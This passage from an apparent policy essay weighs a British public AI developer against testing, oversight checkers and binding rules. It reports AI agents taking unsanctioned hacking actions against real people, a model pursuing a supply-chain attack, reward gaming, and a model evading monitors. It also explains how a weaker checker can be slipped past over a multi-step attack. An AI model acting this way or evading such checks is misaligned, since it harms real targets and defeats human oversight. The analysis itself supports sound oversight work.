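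Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly, so the test did not cause that decision. But the institute published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and Kendall and Jarvis used them in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and urged companies to adopt basic protections. It is unclear how many companies did.

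Testing has risks of its own. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test systems. A public developer might do no better, since even a specialist public safety body had much the same kind of accident as the companies it tests.

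### Losing access and getting it back

The institute depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, although similar American organisations had access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States.

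Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

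In October the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. He announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but The Indian Express reports that he named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan conceded that a country relying on "someone else's technology" could not assume that any arrangement would be permanent.

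A British public developer would not have solved this problem, because testing its own model could not have revealed what Mythos 5.1 could do. Competing with the companies might also have led them to withdraw some of the institute's remaining access. Britain could perhaps have traded a model as good as Mythos 5.1 for access, but one six months older would have had little value in such a deal.

Legislation might work better. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would give the institute some leverage over models that companies want to sell in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

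### What lawmakers learn, and how fast they act

The November letter shows that technical staff can reach a head of government without running a developer. In it, De Zoete and Burnikell warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. One reason they gave was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

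Burnham cited the warning before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The £500 million mentioned in the announcement for AI testing, cyber defence and related work was already in the Budget.

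A public developer would know some things that testers do not. Its engineers would have seen how training goes wrong and could tell ministers what a proposed safety rule would cost. That knowledge would probably stay useful for about a year. A team that had never run reinforcement learning at large scale, for example, might not have foreseen the faulty training tasks that Anthropic found in the spring of 2026.

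But governments often act so slowly that a few months' lag in their advisers' knowledge makes little difference. In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". At the start of December, the government expected to publish it on the 9th, almost eight months after the letter. If capabilities double every four months, they doubled almost twice in that time. In late November, with the plan still unpublished, a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham believes AI assisted the attack.

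### LawZero and the problem of a weaker checker

A developer could check models while they are in use instead of testing them before release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a system that could do this, called "Scientist AI". TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes it as a system that makes predictions about the world but cannot act in it. Most leading developers are building agents, which make and carry out plans.

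Bengio sees Scientist AI partly as an independent layer of oversight for more powerful systems, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). An agent would propose an action, such as running a program. Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

This is useful only if the checker has no aims of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument, published in July, that it would have none. Training would teach the checker to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it would try to explain human writing instead of imitating the writers' goals. Training would also reward it for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for what happens after it answers, so it would gain nothing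 by manipulating people.

To cause serious harm, the system would have to give dishonest answers in a coordinated way over a long period, and nothing in the training would push it to do that. Bengio's team concludes that, under certain conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system this way is extremely small. The result is theoretical, and LawZero has not yet shown that the method works in a model as capable as today's best.

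Even an honest checker will report a low risk if an agent writes a program with a flaw too subtle for it to detect, and the guardrail will then let the program run. Bengio accepts this in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, where he says that the checker must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A checker six months behind the frontier would not meet that standard for a frontier agent.

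LawZero started with $30 million, enough for about two training runs the size of Falcon-180B's. It planned to demonstrate its method on open models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. A public developer might be well suited to host the project, but Bengio's plan would require that developer to keep up with the frontier.

Some experiments suggest that his standard is too strict, at least for now. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues told GPT-4 to hide faults in programs and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to look for them. People then reviewed the few most suspicious programs. This combination worked considerably better than simpler safeguards, partly because noticing something suspicious in a program is easier than writing a good one.

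Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how quickly this advantage disappears in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had stronger and weaker models play games in which one tried to deceive or outargue the other, and rated the models on a scale like the one used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points in eleven games. With a gap that size between the models, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in debates, but only 10 percent of the time when the task was to find hidden faults in code.

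Repeated checks can make a poor checker more useful. Suppose it notices only one harmful step in ten. An agent attempting a 32-step attack, like the one in the institute's simulation, would get through undetected with a probability of

0.9³² ≈ 3 percent.

This assumes that the checker's chance of noticing one step doesn't depend on whether it notices the others. An agent that had learned what the checker overlooks might complete all 32 steps unnoticed, and OpenAI has found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading some monitors. False alarms are a problem too. If agents take a million harmless actions a day and the checker wrongly stops one in a thousand, somebody has to review 1,000 false alarms every day.

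A weaker checker could therefore add some protection when people, secrecy and other safeguards support it, but nobody should rely on it alone to contain a much more capable agent. A careless developer could also choose not to install it.

LawZero has since turned to work that might help sooner. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio says the Hugging Face attack and Mythos's hacking ability made him expect trouble earlier. The group now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats at a task and tries to hide it. Other developers could adopt the method even if LawZero's own models never reached the frontier.

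### Whether a safety-minded developer has to lead

Anthropic has long argued that safety-minded developers need frontier models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study those problems. A leading developer can also set an example that others feel pressure to follow. Events in 2026 gave this argument some support, as Anthropic's staff saw Mythos Preview learning to game its rewards during training, months before outsiders could test it.

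Researchers need access to the strongest systems, but they can get it without owning one. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed letting inspectors work inside their companies. Inspectors could watch training as it happened without adding another competitor. Unlike a developer, though, they could not decide what to train next, and a company that had admitted them voluntarily could ask them to leave.

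Critics reply that even a careful company adds to the danger by trying to lead. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports on a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and others. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning the public that such AI could be uncontrollable. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank that also backs LawZero, cites a METR report as evidence that this work has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. Bengio told CBS News that even safety researchers at the companies are "in some ways" contributing to the danger.

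In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra rivals generally lead everyone to take less care, and a public developer could have the same effect. If it were two years behind, it would put little pressure on private companies to hurry, since none would fear losing to it. The pressure would be much greater if it were one month behind, which is also when it would be most useful for protecting people by finding software flaws and studying new dangers. The government could reduce the pressure by promising not to overtake the companies, but only if they believed the promise.

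Others think falling behind would matter much less if binding rules covered every developer. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Brakel calls for independent, binding oversight and warns governments not to shield companies from liability in return. He also wants investment in ways to verify how AI chips are used, which could support an agreement between the United States and China. Bengio would focus on the computing power that companies use to train new models.

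In the thought experiment, a law that halved each rival's risk to 5 percent would lower the total risk from 27 to 14 percent. If one of the three rivals were abroad and ignored the law, the total would be 19 percent. The public developer's lag would not affect either figure. Even if the developer were years behind, it could still help by showing that the rules were practical, but the law would provide most of the protection.

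Such rules are a long way off. Burnham hopes for an agreement when G20 leaders meet in November 2027, but President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Even if every government enforced such rules, attackers could use open-weight models they had already downloaded, so defenders would still need to find the flaws first.
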